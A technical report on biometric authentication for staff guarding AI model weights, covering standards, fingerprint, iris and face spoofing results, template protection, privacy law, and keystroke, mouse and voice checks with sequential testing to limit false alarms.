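The limits on false acceptances below apply only to zero-effort impostors.

| Standard | False acceptances | False rejections | What counts as one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63B-4 | 1 in 10,000 at most, in every demographic group | Below 5% recommended | One comparison |
| FIDO, levels 1 and 2 | 1% in the laboratory; 1 in 10,000 in the vendor's data | 7% in the laboratory; 5% in the vendor's data | One transaction |
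| FIDO, levels 1+ and 2+ | 1 in 10,000 in the laboratory | 5% in the laboratory | One transaction |

The FIDO Alliance applies the laboratory limit on false rejections to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, so a product's measured rate has to be somewhat below 5% or 7% to pass. It counts a transaction as a rejection if the sensor never gets a usable scan. It also keeps the threshold fixed throughout the test, so a vendor can't measure false rejections at a lenient setting and false acceptances at a strict one.

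A certified device may still allow several transactions (FIDO gives five as an example) before it switches to a PIN. Each transaction gives an impostor another chance, so a company should find out how many the device allows as well as the certificate's level.

The iris results in the table of error rates are far better than these limits require, but NIST accepts a biometric only when the person also presents a physical authenticator, such as a key or card. One reason is that measured false match rates don't include active impersonation. Another is that biometric traits aren't secret. People leave fingerprints on objects they touch and show their faces in public, and a good camera can capture an iris pattern. The system must therefore rely on the sensor to confirm that the trait came from a living person in front of it, and a remote server may be unable to check a sensor in someone's home.

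Some techniques let a company revoke a compromised template, but NIST notes that they are not widely available. Requiring a physical device as well limits the damage, because someone with a copy of an employee's fingerprint must also obtain her security key. NIST also objects that a biometric comparison, unlike a cryptographic signature, gives only a probability of a match.

### Where the comparison takes place

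A fingerprint reader can compare a scan with a template stored on the employee's device, on a company-issued smart card, or on a central server. Where the template is stored affects what the company can conclude from a match.

| Place | What the server learns from a match | Who usually controls enrolment | Templates at risk in one break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key or phone | The device accepted a PIN or an enrolled trait | The owner | One device's |
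| Smart card | The card accepted a trait | The company | One card's |
| Central server | The scan matched a named employee's template | The company | Everyone's |

When a fingerprint unlocks a security key, the server's only information about the finger comes from the user verification flag in the key's signed reply. If the flag shows that the key didn't verify its user, NIST says to treat the login as single-factor. A positive flag shows that the key accepted someone, but not which finger was used, and the standard FIDO2 flag is the same for a fingerprint and a PIN. If the owner has enrolled an accomplice's finger, the flag is therefore the same for the accomplice's login as for the owner's.

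When a security key stores and checks the fingerprint itself, the fingerprint never leaves the key, and an attacker who wants the templates of 200 people has to break into 200 keys. For this reason NIST recommends comparing biometrics locally. But its guidelines cover government services that may hold data on millions of people. An AI company with a few hundred authorised staff would lose less if a central store were breached, and it has more reason to confirm whose finger was scanned.

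If the company uses a central server to match scans, NIST requires the system to authenticate the sensor, or the machine that contains it, before capturing a scan. Otherwise, an attacker could plug in a device that sends stored images. The scan must travel over a protected connection to the server, which may accept scans only from particular models of sensor. The company also has to encrypt the templates and restrict who can read them. An administrator who can replace a template can let anyone in, so changing a template should require the same second approval as changing a security key.

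A company can enrol an employee in person and write her fingerprint template to a smart card that she can't alter. This avoids a central collection of fingerprints and prevents her from adding an accomplice's finger. When she authenticates, a reader captures her fingerprint and sends its features to the card, which compares them with the template and signs a reply. The chip has little computing power, which may limit accuracy. NIST has tested fingerprint matching on cards separately, in MINEX II. The reader also has to be trustworthy, because the card can't check whether the features came from a real finger.

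### At a data-centre door and at a workstation

At a data-centre door, the company owns the reader, bolts it to the wall and can put a guard or camera beside it, so it can be reasonably confident in a central comparison. An employee presents a badge that signs a challenge, an iris camera compares both eyes with the template for that badge, and the log records the person whose iris matched. Someone who has stolen or borrowed the badge fails the iris comparison.

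Some companies would prefer to do without the badge. NIST's authentication rules don't allow this, but it is less dangerous with iris recognition than with fingerprints. The fingerprint reader in the earlier example would admit about 2% of strangers if it searched 200 records. The best IREX IX search algorithm implies about a 1 in 800,000 chance of admitting a stranger for the same search, though this extrapolates well beyond the conditions Quinn and colleagues tested. The algorithm would also turn away about 0.7% of genuine attempts, or 16 of the 2,400 daily checks in the earlier fingerprint example.

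Speed also matters at a busy door. The algorithm in NIST's May 2026 report took 3.5 seconds to turn a pair of iris images into a template and a quarter of a second to run the search. From 30 November 2026, NIST planned to admit only algorithms that need less than two seconds per image on its test machine.

At a workstation, the company has less control over what happens around the sensor and relies more on evidence from the employee's own device. A security key that she unlocks with a fingerprint is probably good enough for ordinary email, even though she could lend it. Before an engineer exports a checkpoint, the company can require a card that it enrolled itself or a separate reader that it manages, and refuse to accept a PIN in place of the fingerprint.

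When an employee logs in by face recognition, the system also has to ask for a deliberate action, such as pressing a button. A laptop's camera may capture her face while she is reading something else, so NIST doesn't treat a face match alone as evidence that she meant to log in. NIST also requires separate biometric checks for unlocking the laptop or phone and for releasing a login credential, although the employee may use the same finger for both. Organisations may relax this requirement on devices they manage if the devices lock after a short period of inactivity.

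Checking the finger only at sensitive actions also keeps false rejections manageable. If staff export checkpoints 20 times a day and the reader wrongly rejects 5% of transactions, about one export a day needs another attempt. An insider willing to misuse her access will still pass the check with her own finger.

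## Fake biometrics and stolen biometric data

False match rates don't account for attackers who prepare. An attacker who wants to pass as an engineer can show a fingerprint sensor a copy of her finger, feed a recording of her face into the software, or replace her stored biometric record. Researchers have measured the first kind of attack, showing a fake to a sensor, much more thoroughly than the other two.

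### Three points of attack

In a presentation attack, someone shows the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a printed photograph, a mask, a patterned contact lens or a cast of a fingertip. The attacker needs a copy of the employee's trait and access to a sensor. At a data-centre door, they may also have to use the fake in front of a guard or camera.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the sensor and sends the software a false image or video as though the sensor had just captured it. *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2024) divides injected material into replayed recordings, deepfakes, and images with subtle changes designed to mislead recognition software. Remote checks are the most exposed, because ordinary operating systems can't verify that a video comes from a real camera. Encrypting the connection to the server doesn't stop this, since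 the false video enters before encryption.

An attacker can also tamper with the stored template or the match result. This usually requires administrator rights, so insiders are best placed to do it. If an attacker replaces an employee's template with his own, even an accurate reader will accept him as that employee. The FIDO Alliance cites international guidance that leaves most attacks behind the sensor to general IT security evaluation, so a biometric test report may not cover them. A company can detect altered templates by signing each one at enrolment and checking the signature before every comparison, provided that the administrator can't use the signing key.

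### How detectors work

Presentation attack detection, which vendors usually call liveness detection, defends against fake biometrics. Some detectors use special lights or cameras, while others use only software trained on genuine and fake images.

| Method | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Light response | How skin or eye tissue absorbs and scatters light | A material with similar optical properties |
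| Depth | Whether the face or finger has a natural shape | A mask or other solid copy |
| Pulse | Slight changes in colour as blood flows | A fake that covers only part of a living person |
| Challenge and response | Whether the person reacts correctly to an unpredictable request | Software that can generate the reaction in time |
| Signed sensor data | Whether an approved sensor captured the image | A fake in front of that sensor |

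Challenge and response can also expose injected video. The FIDO Alliance gives the examples of shining coloured lights on the face in a random order and asking the person to say a phrase they didn't know in advance. It expects these challenges to help most against less sophisticated attackers.

A sensor with its own secret key can sign each image, much as a security key signs a challenge. The signature shows that the image came from that sensor, but the sensor will also sign an image of a mask. A company therefore needs signed images to stop injection and a liveness check to stop fakes.

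### How testers count successful fakes

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing these defences, defines separate error rates for the detector and for the whole system:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of fakes of one kind that the detector classifies as genuine.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the detector classifies as fakes.
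- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of fakes of one kind, presented in order to impersonate someone, that the whole system accepts.

An attacker's fake has to pass the detector and also match the employee's template, so the share of fakes the whole system accepts (the IAPAR) is usually lower than the share that pass the detector (the APCER).

The rates apply to one kind of fake at a time because the attacker chooses which kind to use. Suppose a reader accepts 1% of fakes of each of 13 kinds and 50% of a fourteenth. Its average across the 14 kinds is 4.5%, but an attacker who knows about the weakness has a 50% chance of getting a fake accepted. For tests of whole systems, the standard recommends reporting the highest APCER for any kind of fake, as Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues explain in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (2023).

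### Fingerprints

The LivDet competitions, which began in 2009, test detectors on fakes that the organisers prepare. In the 2023 fingerprint competition, 17 algorithms classified images from four scanners as genuine or fake. The organisers supplied genuine and fake training images from two of the scanners, but only genuine images from the other two, whose make they kept secret. *LivDet2023* (Micheletto, Casula et al., 2023) reports that the algorithms accepted an average of 14.9% of fakes on the known scanners and 39.6% on the unknown ones.

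All the test fakes were made of materials absent from the training images, so new materials alone can't explain the gap. The mix of fakes also differed between scanners, so the change of scanner may not explain all of it either. Individual algorithms varied widely around the average, with APCERs ranging from below 1% to 100% on one of the unknown scanners.

Adding a fake detector can also cause a system to reject more genuine users. On one known scanner, the winning algorithm misclassified only 0.05% of genuine prints as fakes, but the complete system rejected 15% of genuine comparisons. Micheletto and colleagues link such high rejection rates to adding fake detection. Because the detector misclassified so few genuine prints, most of the rejections probably came from the matching software or from the way the system combined the two scores. At 15%, the 200 staff in the earlier example would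 face 360 false rejections a day instead of 24.

In 2025 the organisers provided no training images. In *LivDet2025*, Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues (2025) tested conventional fakes, which require the finger owner's cooperation, and "ScreenSpoof" fakes, which are made from prints left on a phone screen. JIIOV Technology's complete system was the most accurate. Its detector passed about 7% of conventional fakes and 46% to 49% of ScreenSpoof fakes as real, depending on the scanner. After also comparing the prints, the system accepted about 5% of conventional fakes and 26% to 30% of ScreenSpoof fakes.

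This difference matters to a company worried about insiders because an employee can willingly help copy her own finger, while an innocent colleague's finger can be copied from a print left behind. JIIOV's system was much worse at protecting against the second kind of copy. Orrù and colleagues see the ScreenSpoof results as evidence that detectors still generalise poorly to unknown attacks. However, JIIOV had trained its software on data from earlier competitions, and the 2023 competition had already used ScreenSpoof fakes, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the results.

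Another entry, from the Brazilian university UNIFESP, accepted only 0.2% of fakes but rejected 99.7% of genuine comparisons, which would make it unusable for door access. The 2023 revision of the standard emphasizes RIAPAR, a measure that combines accepted fakes with rejected genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *ID R&D breaks down new biometric spoof evaluation metric RIAPAR*.

A change of sensor can have a similar effect. Dermalog, a German biometrics company, entered the test with software that reads fingerprints from phone photographs. The software's training data included some of the test's sensors, and it was at least 95% accurate on two iPhones and a Samsung phone. On a Huawei phone that was not in its training data, it rejected more than 93% of genuine prints.

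### Irises and faces

Iris results also depend heavily on which fakes the organisers choose. The best average error in LivDet-Iris rose from about 3.6% in 2017 to about 29% in 2020, when the organisers introduced several new kinds of fake. The 2020 winner accepted 59.1% of fakes and rejected only 0.46% of genuine irises, according to Biometric Update's *Competition results show iris biometric liveness detection a work in progress*, so its average error greatly understates how often it accepted fakes.

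In 2023 eight algorithms classified 13,332 iris images as genuine or fake, and about half were genuine. The best average error was 22% when Tinsley and colleagues gave each kind of fake equal weight, and 37% when they weighted each kind by its number of images. With equal weights, four images of patterned contact lenses count as much as 2,000 computer-generated irises, while with the other method the 6,000 generated images dominate the result. A buyer can't tell from either figure how well a reader detects contact lenses.

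In the 2025 competition's separate test of modern patterned contact lenses, Dermalog's detector was 99.99% accurate, according to Biometric Update's *Dermalog dominates in iris biometrics liveness detection competition*. The organisers concluded that current software can detect such lenses. They found that irises morphed by deep-learning software were still difficult to detect, as were common fakes in the conditions of a real payment system.

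Detectors of fake faces have the same weakness. According to *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (2021), literature surveys found that these detectors recognise familiar fakes well but often miss unfamiliar or more sophisticated ones. The organisers of the LivDet-Face 2021 competition therefore provided no training set, so that entrants couldn't tune their software to the test.

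Detectors make more errors on new kinds of fake because they learn the differences between genuine traits and the particular fakes in their training data. A detector that has learned to spot printer dots may miss a glass eye. Larger models don't automatically solve this. *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested five general-purpose image models on iris fakes, using 81,024 near-infrared images and a separate visible-light set. The models performed fairly well on new datasets from similar sensors, but they failed to detect new kinds of fake reliably and did much worse when the images changed from infrared to visible light.

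Anand and colleagues suggest that the models' training is part of the cause. The models learn to ignore small variations such as sensor noise, but the signs of a fake are often small variations too. Light retraining on iris images helped with some new datasets but often made the models worse at detecting new kinds of fake.

### Injected images and deepfakes

Tests for injection attacks are less mature. The FIDO Alliance measures how often a remote face check accepts a fake, but for injection it only requires vendors to document their protections and a laboratory to verify the documents. It says future versions may include penetration tests.

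Tinsley and colleagues note that attackers are more likely to inject computer-generated irises than to show them to a camera, so the 37% error above largely measures how well software detects images suited to injection. In the LivDet2025 fingerprint competition, Orrù and colleagues made subtle digital changes to images of fake fingerprints without knowing how the detectors worked. For one ScreenSpoof material, the changes raised the APCER of JIIOV's detector from 31% to 78%. They did not worsen UNIFESP's detector, which suggests that vulnerability depends on a detector's design. Orrù and colleagues call their own attacks "relatively naive", so a skilled attacker might do better.

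A company can also look outside the image for signs of injection. Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) trained software on technical data from authentic users' sessions, and report in *Virtual camera detection* that it can identify injected video. They all work for Verigram, a company in Kazakhstan, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Such tests now have a technical specification, CEN/TS 18099. iProov (2025), which sells face verification, says it passed at the "High" level in a September 2025 test by the laboratory Ingenium Biometrics. A pass means the product withstood the attacks the laboratory tried, which is weaker evidence than a measured error rate. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has also added criteria for injection detection, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria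 for latest NIST revision*.

### What a certificate covers

NIST requires fake detection for face recognition at login but only recommends it for fingerprints and irises. It also recommends that tests show the system accepts fewer than 7% of fakes, a measure called the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR). For login devices, the FIDO Alliance allows a rate of up to 15% for each kind of fake at certification levels 1 and 1+, and up to 7% at levels 2 and 2+. For remote face checks, the rate must be at most 7% for each kind of fake and below 4% across all attempts with a fake.

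These limits are much looser than the limit of 1 in 10,000 for impostors who make no effort. If a reader accepts 7% of fakes of a given type, an attacker using one is 700 times as likely to succeed on one try. In five independent tries, the attacker would succeed about 30% of the time, or 56% if the reader accepts 15%. In the ten tries that NIST allows for systems with fake detection, the chance at a 7% rate is about 52%. Real tries aren't independent, because a poor fake may fail every time. Vendors also tend to aim well below the limits so that an unlucky test result doesn't keep them from being certified.

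FIDO laboratories test a sensor against 14 kinds of fake at two levels of difficulty, with 15 test subjects. A certificate is good evidence about those kinds on that sensor, but it gives no upper limit on how often another kind would succeed. Testing more people would give more precise rates for the known fakes, but no information about new ones. A buyer can ask the vendor to leave each kind out of training in turn and report how well the detector recognises it. This is a better guide to future fakes, though not a guarantee.

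### Why a company can't replace a leaked fingerprint

A copied fingerprint is harder to replace than a lost security key, because an employee has only ten fingers, two irises and one face to enroll. An attacker can use the copy for as long as any system accepts that trait, so a theft from one employer can weaken security at another. Storing templates instead of images doesn't remove the risk, because researchers have made working fake fingers from standard minutiae templates.

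The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) suffered the best-known theft of biometric data. In 2015 it disclosed that intruders had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people. It first estimated that the records included the fingerprints of 1.1 million people, then raised the figure to 5.6 million that September. OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, told Congress that the intruders had used a login stolen from a contractor. US officials suspected China, which denied involvement.

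OPM said at the time that thieves had only limited ways to misuse the fingerprints, but that this could change as technology improved. Someone who was 30 in 2015 could spend another three decades in sensitive jobs with the same fingerprints. The stolen prints could also expose an intelligence officer who travels under another name.

The stolen records included answers to the SF-86, the form on which clearance applicants list their relatives, foreign contacts and financial problems. The draft SL5 standard would have AI companies collect similar information from all their staff. If a company stored this information with its fingerprint templates, a thief who stole both could use them to impersonate its engineers and extort them. Keeping the two on separate systems with separate administrators would reduce that risk.

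### Protecting templates and what it costs

A company protects passwords by storing their hashes, but hashing doesn't work for fingerprints, because even a slight difference between two scans of the same finger produces an unrelated hash. Template protection aims to preserve the similarity between scans while preventing a thief from reconstructing the trait or linking records of the same person in two databases. The company should also be able to cancel a stolen template and create a new one from the same trait.

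A cancelable template is a deliberately distorted version of the original. For a face embedding x, one method multiplies x by a random matrix R and keeps only the signs of the results:

b = sign(Rx)

If the angle between two embeddings is θ degrees, each bit of their templates has a θ/180 chance of differing, so similar faces still give similar templates. After a theft, the company chooses a new R and re-enrols its staff.

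Keeping only the signs discards information, which reduces accuracy. If the cosine similarity were always 0.6 between two photographs of the same person and always 0 between photographs of different people, the original embeddings would separate the two cases perfectly. At a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000, a system using 128-bit templates would reject the right person about 18% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for 256-bit templates. But a thief who has R can also learn more about the original face from a longer template.

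Test results can be misleading when each employee has her own secret matrix. Strangers' templates will hardly ever match, so the error rate looks excellent, but much of that performance comes from the matrix rather than the face. A fair test also measures the error rate when the impostor has stolen the victim's matrix.

Encrypted matching loses little accuracy. With homomorphic encryption, a server can calculate the similarity of two embeddings without decrypting either. Rounding changes the result slightly, and the calculation takes much longer than with unencrypted embeddings. The delay is a small problem for a company with 200 staff that checks each person against one record. Whoever holds the decryption key can still read the templates, so the database administrators shouldn't hold it.

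Keeping the template on the employee's own card or security key avoids both the distortion and the central storage. But no template protection stops a colleague from copying a fingerprint left on a coffee cup.

### Consent and the law

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers fingerprints, voiceprints, iris and retina scans, and scans of the hand or face. Before a private employer collects any of these, it must tell the employee in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a retention policy and destroy the data once the purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the employee's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. It can't sell the data and usually needs consent to disclose it.

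Employees can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019) that they don't have to show actual harm. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023) it ruled that every scan without proper consent is a separate violation. At 2,400 scans a day, the company in the earlier example could have faced claims of $2.4 million for each day of negligent collection. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. That would reduce the total to $200,000 for 200 staff, however long the collection lasted.

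BIPA allows an employer to make the release a condition of employment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is much stricter. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent, but consent must be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers freely given consent unlikely in most workplaces because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing.

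Consent could still be valid if staff can choose a badge and PIN instead without any disadvantage. But a company may want to make the biometric check mandatory for access to weights. It would then need another exception, such as a national law that permits biometrics at work.

Dutch law allows biometric identification where it is necessary for authentication or security, but the country's regulator fined a company €725,000 in 2020 for using fingerprints to record staff attendance. In 2024 Britain's regulator, applying very similar rules, ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to monitor the attendance of more than 2,000 employees, who had no clear way to opt out.

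An AI company protecting frontier weights has a stronger argument for necessity than an employer that wants accurate timesheets, but it would still have to explain why security keys and guards aren't enough. It would probably also have to assess the risks to its staff before installing the readers. In France, the regulator's workplace rules favour templates that stay under the employee's control, and employers must justify any other arrangement. A fingerprint card that the company enrols and the employee carries would fit those rules better than a central database.

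## Typing, mouse movement, voice and other weak traits

A fingerprint check verifies an employee only at the moment she touches the sensor. If she then walks away from her unlocked laptop, anyone who sits down at it can use her session until it ends or she returns. Employees wouldn't tolerate touching a sensor every minute, so some systems monitor things they already do, such as typing, for signs that someone else has taken over. This is called continuous authentication, and it relies on weak biometrics, which are traits that help narrow down who someone is but are too unreliable to use alone.

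The software extracts features from a window of activity, perhaps a minute of typing or a hundred mouse movements, and scores them against a profile of the employee's earlier activity. One odd window means little, because the employee may be typing with one hand while eating. The software therefore combines the scores from successive windows and acts only when enough evidence has built up.

### Typing rhythm

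Keystroke dynamics uses data on when each key goes down and comes up. The two basic measurements are how long someone holds each key and how long they take to reach the next one. In an example from *Keystroke Dynamics* (Killourhy and Maxion, 2009), a typist held the full stop for 149 milliseconds and pressed "t" 249 milliseconds after releasing it.

Killourhy and Maxion asked 51 people to type the same ten-character password 400 times, over eight sessions on different days. With the Enter key, each repetition gave 31 timings. They then tested 14 detectors, which learned each person's rhythm from the first 200 repetitions and had to tell the last 200 from other people's attempts. The best detector had an average EER of 9.6%. It uses a simple formula:

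distance = Σ |xᵢ − mᵢ| ÷ sᵢ

Here xᵢ is a new timing, mᵢ is the person's average for that timing, and sᵢ is how much it usually varies. A 50-millisecond delay therefore counts more against someone whose timing is normally consistent. The impostor samples were each person's first five attempts at the password, so an attacker who had practised might do better.

Checking how someone types a password is of limited use to a company whose staff log in with security keys. After login, people type whatever their work requires, so the software has to recognise them from new text. *TypeNet* (2020), by Acien, Morales and colleagues, did this with a neural network trained on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people. The network converts a sequence of keystrokes into an embedding, much as face recognition software does with a photograph.

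The company can then enrol a new employee without retraining the network. It stores the embeddings of a few samples of her typing, e₁ to eₖ, and compares each new sample x with all of them:

average distance = (1/k) Σ ‖f(x) − eᵢ‖

where f is the network. If the average is too large, the sample fails. TypeNet's tests covered up to 100,000 people who were not in the training data, and its EER was 4.8% for samples of 50 keystrokes.

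*KVC-onGoing* (Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes the Keystroke Verification Challenge, the largest public comparison of systems that verify people by their typing. Its desktop test uses 15,000 people whose typing was not in the training data. Each typed 15 sentences, with a median length of about 48 keystrokes. Five sentences formed the person's profile, and the other ten were used for testing. The best entry, from the University of Buenos Aires, had an equal error rate (EER) of 3.33%.

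At stricter thresholds, that system would reject legitimate users too often to be practical. It rejected 12% of genuine samples at a false match rate of 1 in 100, and 44% at 1 in 1,000. NIST's limit for biometrics at login is 1 in 10,000.

The EER falls to 0.77% if each person has their own threshold, but the organisers chose each threshold using the same 30 scores from which they calculated the error. A company would have to set its thresholds in advance. Each participant also typed all their sentences in one sitting on one device, so the software may have learned something about the keyboard as well as the typist. That would not help it detect a colleague typing at the employee's own desk.

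The winning system misclassified 5.6% of samples for women aged 45 to 79, compared with 3.2% for men aged 18 to 26.

Results are worse on longer stretches of ordinary typing. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (Dibya, Minar and colleagues, 2026) combined four neural networks to check free typing after login and reported an EER of 10.05%. When the system accepted 5% of impostors, it rejected about 16% of genuine samples.

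### Drift, new keyboards and remote shells

People's typing changes within weeks. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords every week for eight weeks and tested four methods on participants who were not in the training data. The most accurate method had an equal error rate of 14.6% when the profile and the test came from the same week, and 25.5% when the test came seven weeks later. All four methods got worse, and the chance of a wrong decision rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a week. Fingerprints are far more stable. The paper cites a study of more than 15,000 people that found minimal deterioration over up to 12 years.

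One of the four methods was essentially the formula that performed best in Killourhy and Maxion's study. Its equal error rate (EER) was 21.0% even in the same week, more than double the 9.6% in the earlier study. Parkinson and colleagues used different passwords and a harder test, but could not tell which difference mattered most. A vendor's EER from one set of typists is therefore a poor guide to the EER for another set. At a false match rate of 1 in 100, the four methods rejected between 80% and 95% of genuine attempts. The neural networks were trained on data from only about 51 people in each run, so more data would probably improve them.

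A company can update the profile regularly as the employee's typing changes. But if the software uses any typing that passes, an intruder who passes occasionally will gradually train it to accept him. It is safer to update the profile only with typing that closely follows a login with a security key and fingerprint.

Typing recognition seems to suffer less from a new keyboard than one might expect. During Parkinson and colleagues' study, a pandemic lockdown forced participants to switch from university computers to their own, but the switch raised the chance of a wrong decision by only about half a percentage point. *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (2024) retrained TypeNet for a different task, telling students' own writing from assisted writing. The retrained model misclassified 19% to 22% of samples from keyboards absent from the training data, compared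 with 33% to 36% of samples from people absent from it.

Fatigue makes typing checks less accurate, according to *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* (2026). A sprained wrist could suddenly change someone's typing rhythm, and their stored profile would be useless until the wrist healed.

Engineers who handle weights often type into a remote shell, a text window that sends commands to another machine. The server can record when each character arrives but not how long the engineer held the key. In *User Authentication on Remote Connections with Siamese Networks*, Fide and Anarim (2025) measured the effect of this limit by replaying Killourhy and Maxion's typing recordings over an isolated network. One of their own neural networks had an equal error rate (EER) of 6.5% with all 31 timings. With only the ten intervals between key presses, none of the 20 methods they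 tested had an EER below 11.5%.

Encrypting the connection made almost no difference. But when the network software held back small packets and sent several keystrokes together, the best EER rose to 18.9%. Real networks also have congestion, which the isolated test network didn't. The company can avoid most of these network effects by measuring keystroke timings on the laptop, if it trusts the software there.

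The table shows the best result from each of these tests of identity.

| Study | People tested | Sample | Test users in the training data? | Best EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killourhy and Maxion | 51 | One password | Yes, but not the impostors | 9.6% |
| *TypeNet* | Up to 100,000 | 50 keystrokes | No | 4.8% |
| Stragapede and colleagues | 15,000 | One sentence | No | 3.3% |
| Parkinson and colleagues, same week | 85 | One password | No | 14.6% |
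| Parkinson and colleagues, seven weeks later | 85 | One password | No | 25.5% |
| Fide and Anarim, remote connection | 51 | One password | Yes | 11.5% to 18.9% |

The impostors in these tests were other participants typing normally. A real attacker can record an employee's keystrokes with malware, learn her rhythm and have a program reproduce it. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion* cites research by Yu and colleagues in which generative models imitated human typing well enough to threaten these checks. The attacker could send the imitated keystrokes from a small USB device that the laptop recognizes as a keyboard.

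### Mouse movement

Software can also build a profile from the speed, curvature and direction of someone's mouse movements. An older benchmark, *Performance Evaluation of Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Mouse Dynamics*, tested 17 detectors on 58 people. The best six had equal error rates of 8.8% to 11.6% using about six seconds of mouse activity.

Li, Devlen and Hou (2026), in *Temporal Image Representations for Mouse Dynamics Authentication*, turn mouse movements into pictures so that they can use neural networks already trained on images. They take 125 consecutive positions of the cursor and calculate the distance between every pair:

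Dᵢⱼ = √((xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)²)

This gives a grid of 125 by 125 numbers, which they treat as an image. Adding information about speed generally improved the results, because two people may trace similar paths at different speeds. One window of 125 positions was not enough for a practical decision, so they combined the scores from several windows.

Li and colleagues' best approach had an average equal error rate of 0.59% on one public dataset and 12.7% on the hardest test. Versions that kept the cursor's screen position generally did better than those that kept only the shape of the movement. Where someone points may well be a personal habit, but the researchers scaled positions to each user's estimated screen size, so the network might partly be recognising the monitor. That would not help detect an impostor at the employee's desk, who would be using the same monitor. Mouse checks also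 collect little data when an engineer spends the day typing commands.

### Walking, height and weight

A corridor camera can record the length and timing of a person's stride and how their body sways, and a phone's motion sensor can record a similar rhythm from a pocket. Different shoes, a heavy bag or a sore knee change these measurements. Gait might show that the person approaching the server room doesn't walk like the badge's owner, but it gives no evidence about who is typing after people sit down.

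Some data centres have an entry booth that holds one person between two doors. Sensors can measure the person's height and weight and compare them with the record for the badge. To estimate how many people this check would rule out, we can assume that the workforce's weights and heights are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 15 kg and 10 cm. We can also assume that the booth allows 3 kg either way for clothes and meals, and 2 cm for shoes.

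A randomly chosen colleague has about an 11% chance of passing the weight check and the same chance of passing the height check. If height and weight were independent, the chance of passing both would be 1.3%. Tall people tend to be heavier, so about 1.5% is more realistic (assuming a correlation of 0.5). In a company of 200, each employee would have about three colleagues who could pass both checks in their place, and an insider could lend a badge to any of the three.

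The booth is better at counting people, because a second person squeezing in behind the first would add far more than 3 kg. But weighing staff on the way out with the same tolerance wouldn't reveal a hard drive in a bag, since a drive that holds many terabytes weighs well under 1 kg.

### Voices and cloned voices

Speaker recognition software divides a recording into very short slices, measures how the energy in each is spread across frequencies, and uses a neural network to turn these measurements into an embedding. It then compares embeddings as face recognition software does. A cold, background noise or a poor phone line can lower the right person's score.

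An AI company might use voice recognition when an employee phones the help desk, or when a manager approves a request by phone. Voice cloning makes both uses risky. Cloning software can learn a voice from recordings and speak any text in it. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase used to stop attackers who could only play back recordings of the employee, but an attacker with cloning software can generate the phrase in the employee's voice. The attacker can also feed the cloned speech directly into the call, which avoids the distortion of playing it through a loudspeaker.

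Voice recordings of anyone who has given a conference talk or appeared on a podcast are easy to find. Colleagues can record each other in ordinary meetings. A recorder hidden in a conference room, like the one staff found at OpenAI, could collect several executives' voices at once.

A voice match should never be enough to reset a login or approve an export. A mismatch is more useful, because an honest employee rarely sounds like a different person. It gives the help desk a good reason to stop and insist on an in-person check.

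### False alarms and how to reduce them

An error rate of 3% sounds low until the checks become continuous. If the software tests every minute of typing and wrongly rejects 3% of the windows, an employee who types for eight hours can expect

480 × 0.03 ≈ 14 false alarms a day.

The 200 staff in the earlier example would have 2,880 between them, compared with 24 false rejections by their fingerprint readers.

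The remedy is to wait for more evidence. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, gives a rule for how long to wait. After each window, the software updates the ratio

Λ = P(results so far, if it is someone else) ÷ P(results so far, if it is the employee)

It raises an alarm when Λ reaches (1 − β) ÷ α. When Λ falls to β ÷ (1 − α), it clears the employee and starts again from Λ = 1. The acceptable chance that a test of the real employee ends in an alarm is roughly α, and the acceptable chance that a test of an impostor ends in clearance is roughly β.

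If the software wrongly fails the employee in 3% of windows and wrongly passes an impostor in 3%, each failed window multiplies Λ by 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32, and each passed window divides it by 32. With α at 1 in 10,000 and β at 1%, the alarm threshold is 9,900 and the clearance threshold is about 0.01. Two failures in a row bring Λ to about 1,000 and three bring it to about 34,000, so the software raises an alarm once failures outnumber passes by three. It clears the employee once passes outnumber failures by two.

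If the windows are independent, the employee now has about one false alarm every 150 working days instead of 14 a day. All 200 staff together have about 1.3 a day. An impostor who types continuously triggers an alarm after 3.2 minutes on average, or a little longer if the owner's last few windows left Λ low. With error rates of 10% per window, closer to what Dibya and colleagues found for free typing, the same rule takes about six minutes. A real system could use the exact scores instead of a pass or fail, which would usually give a faster decision.

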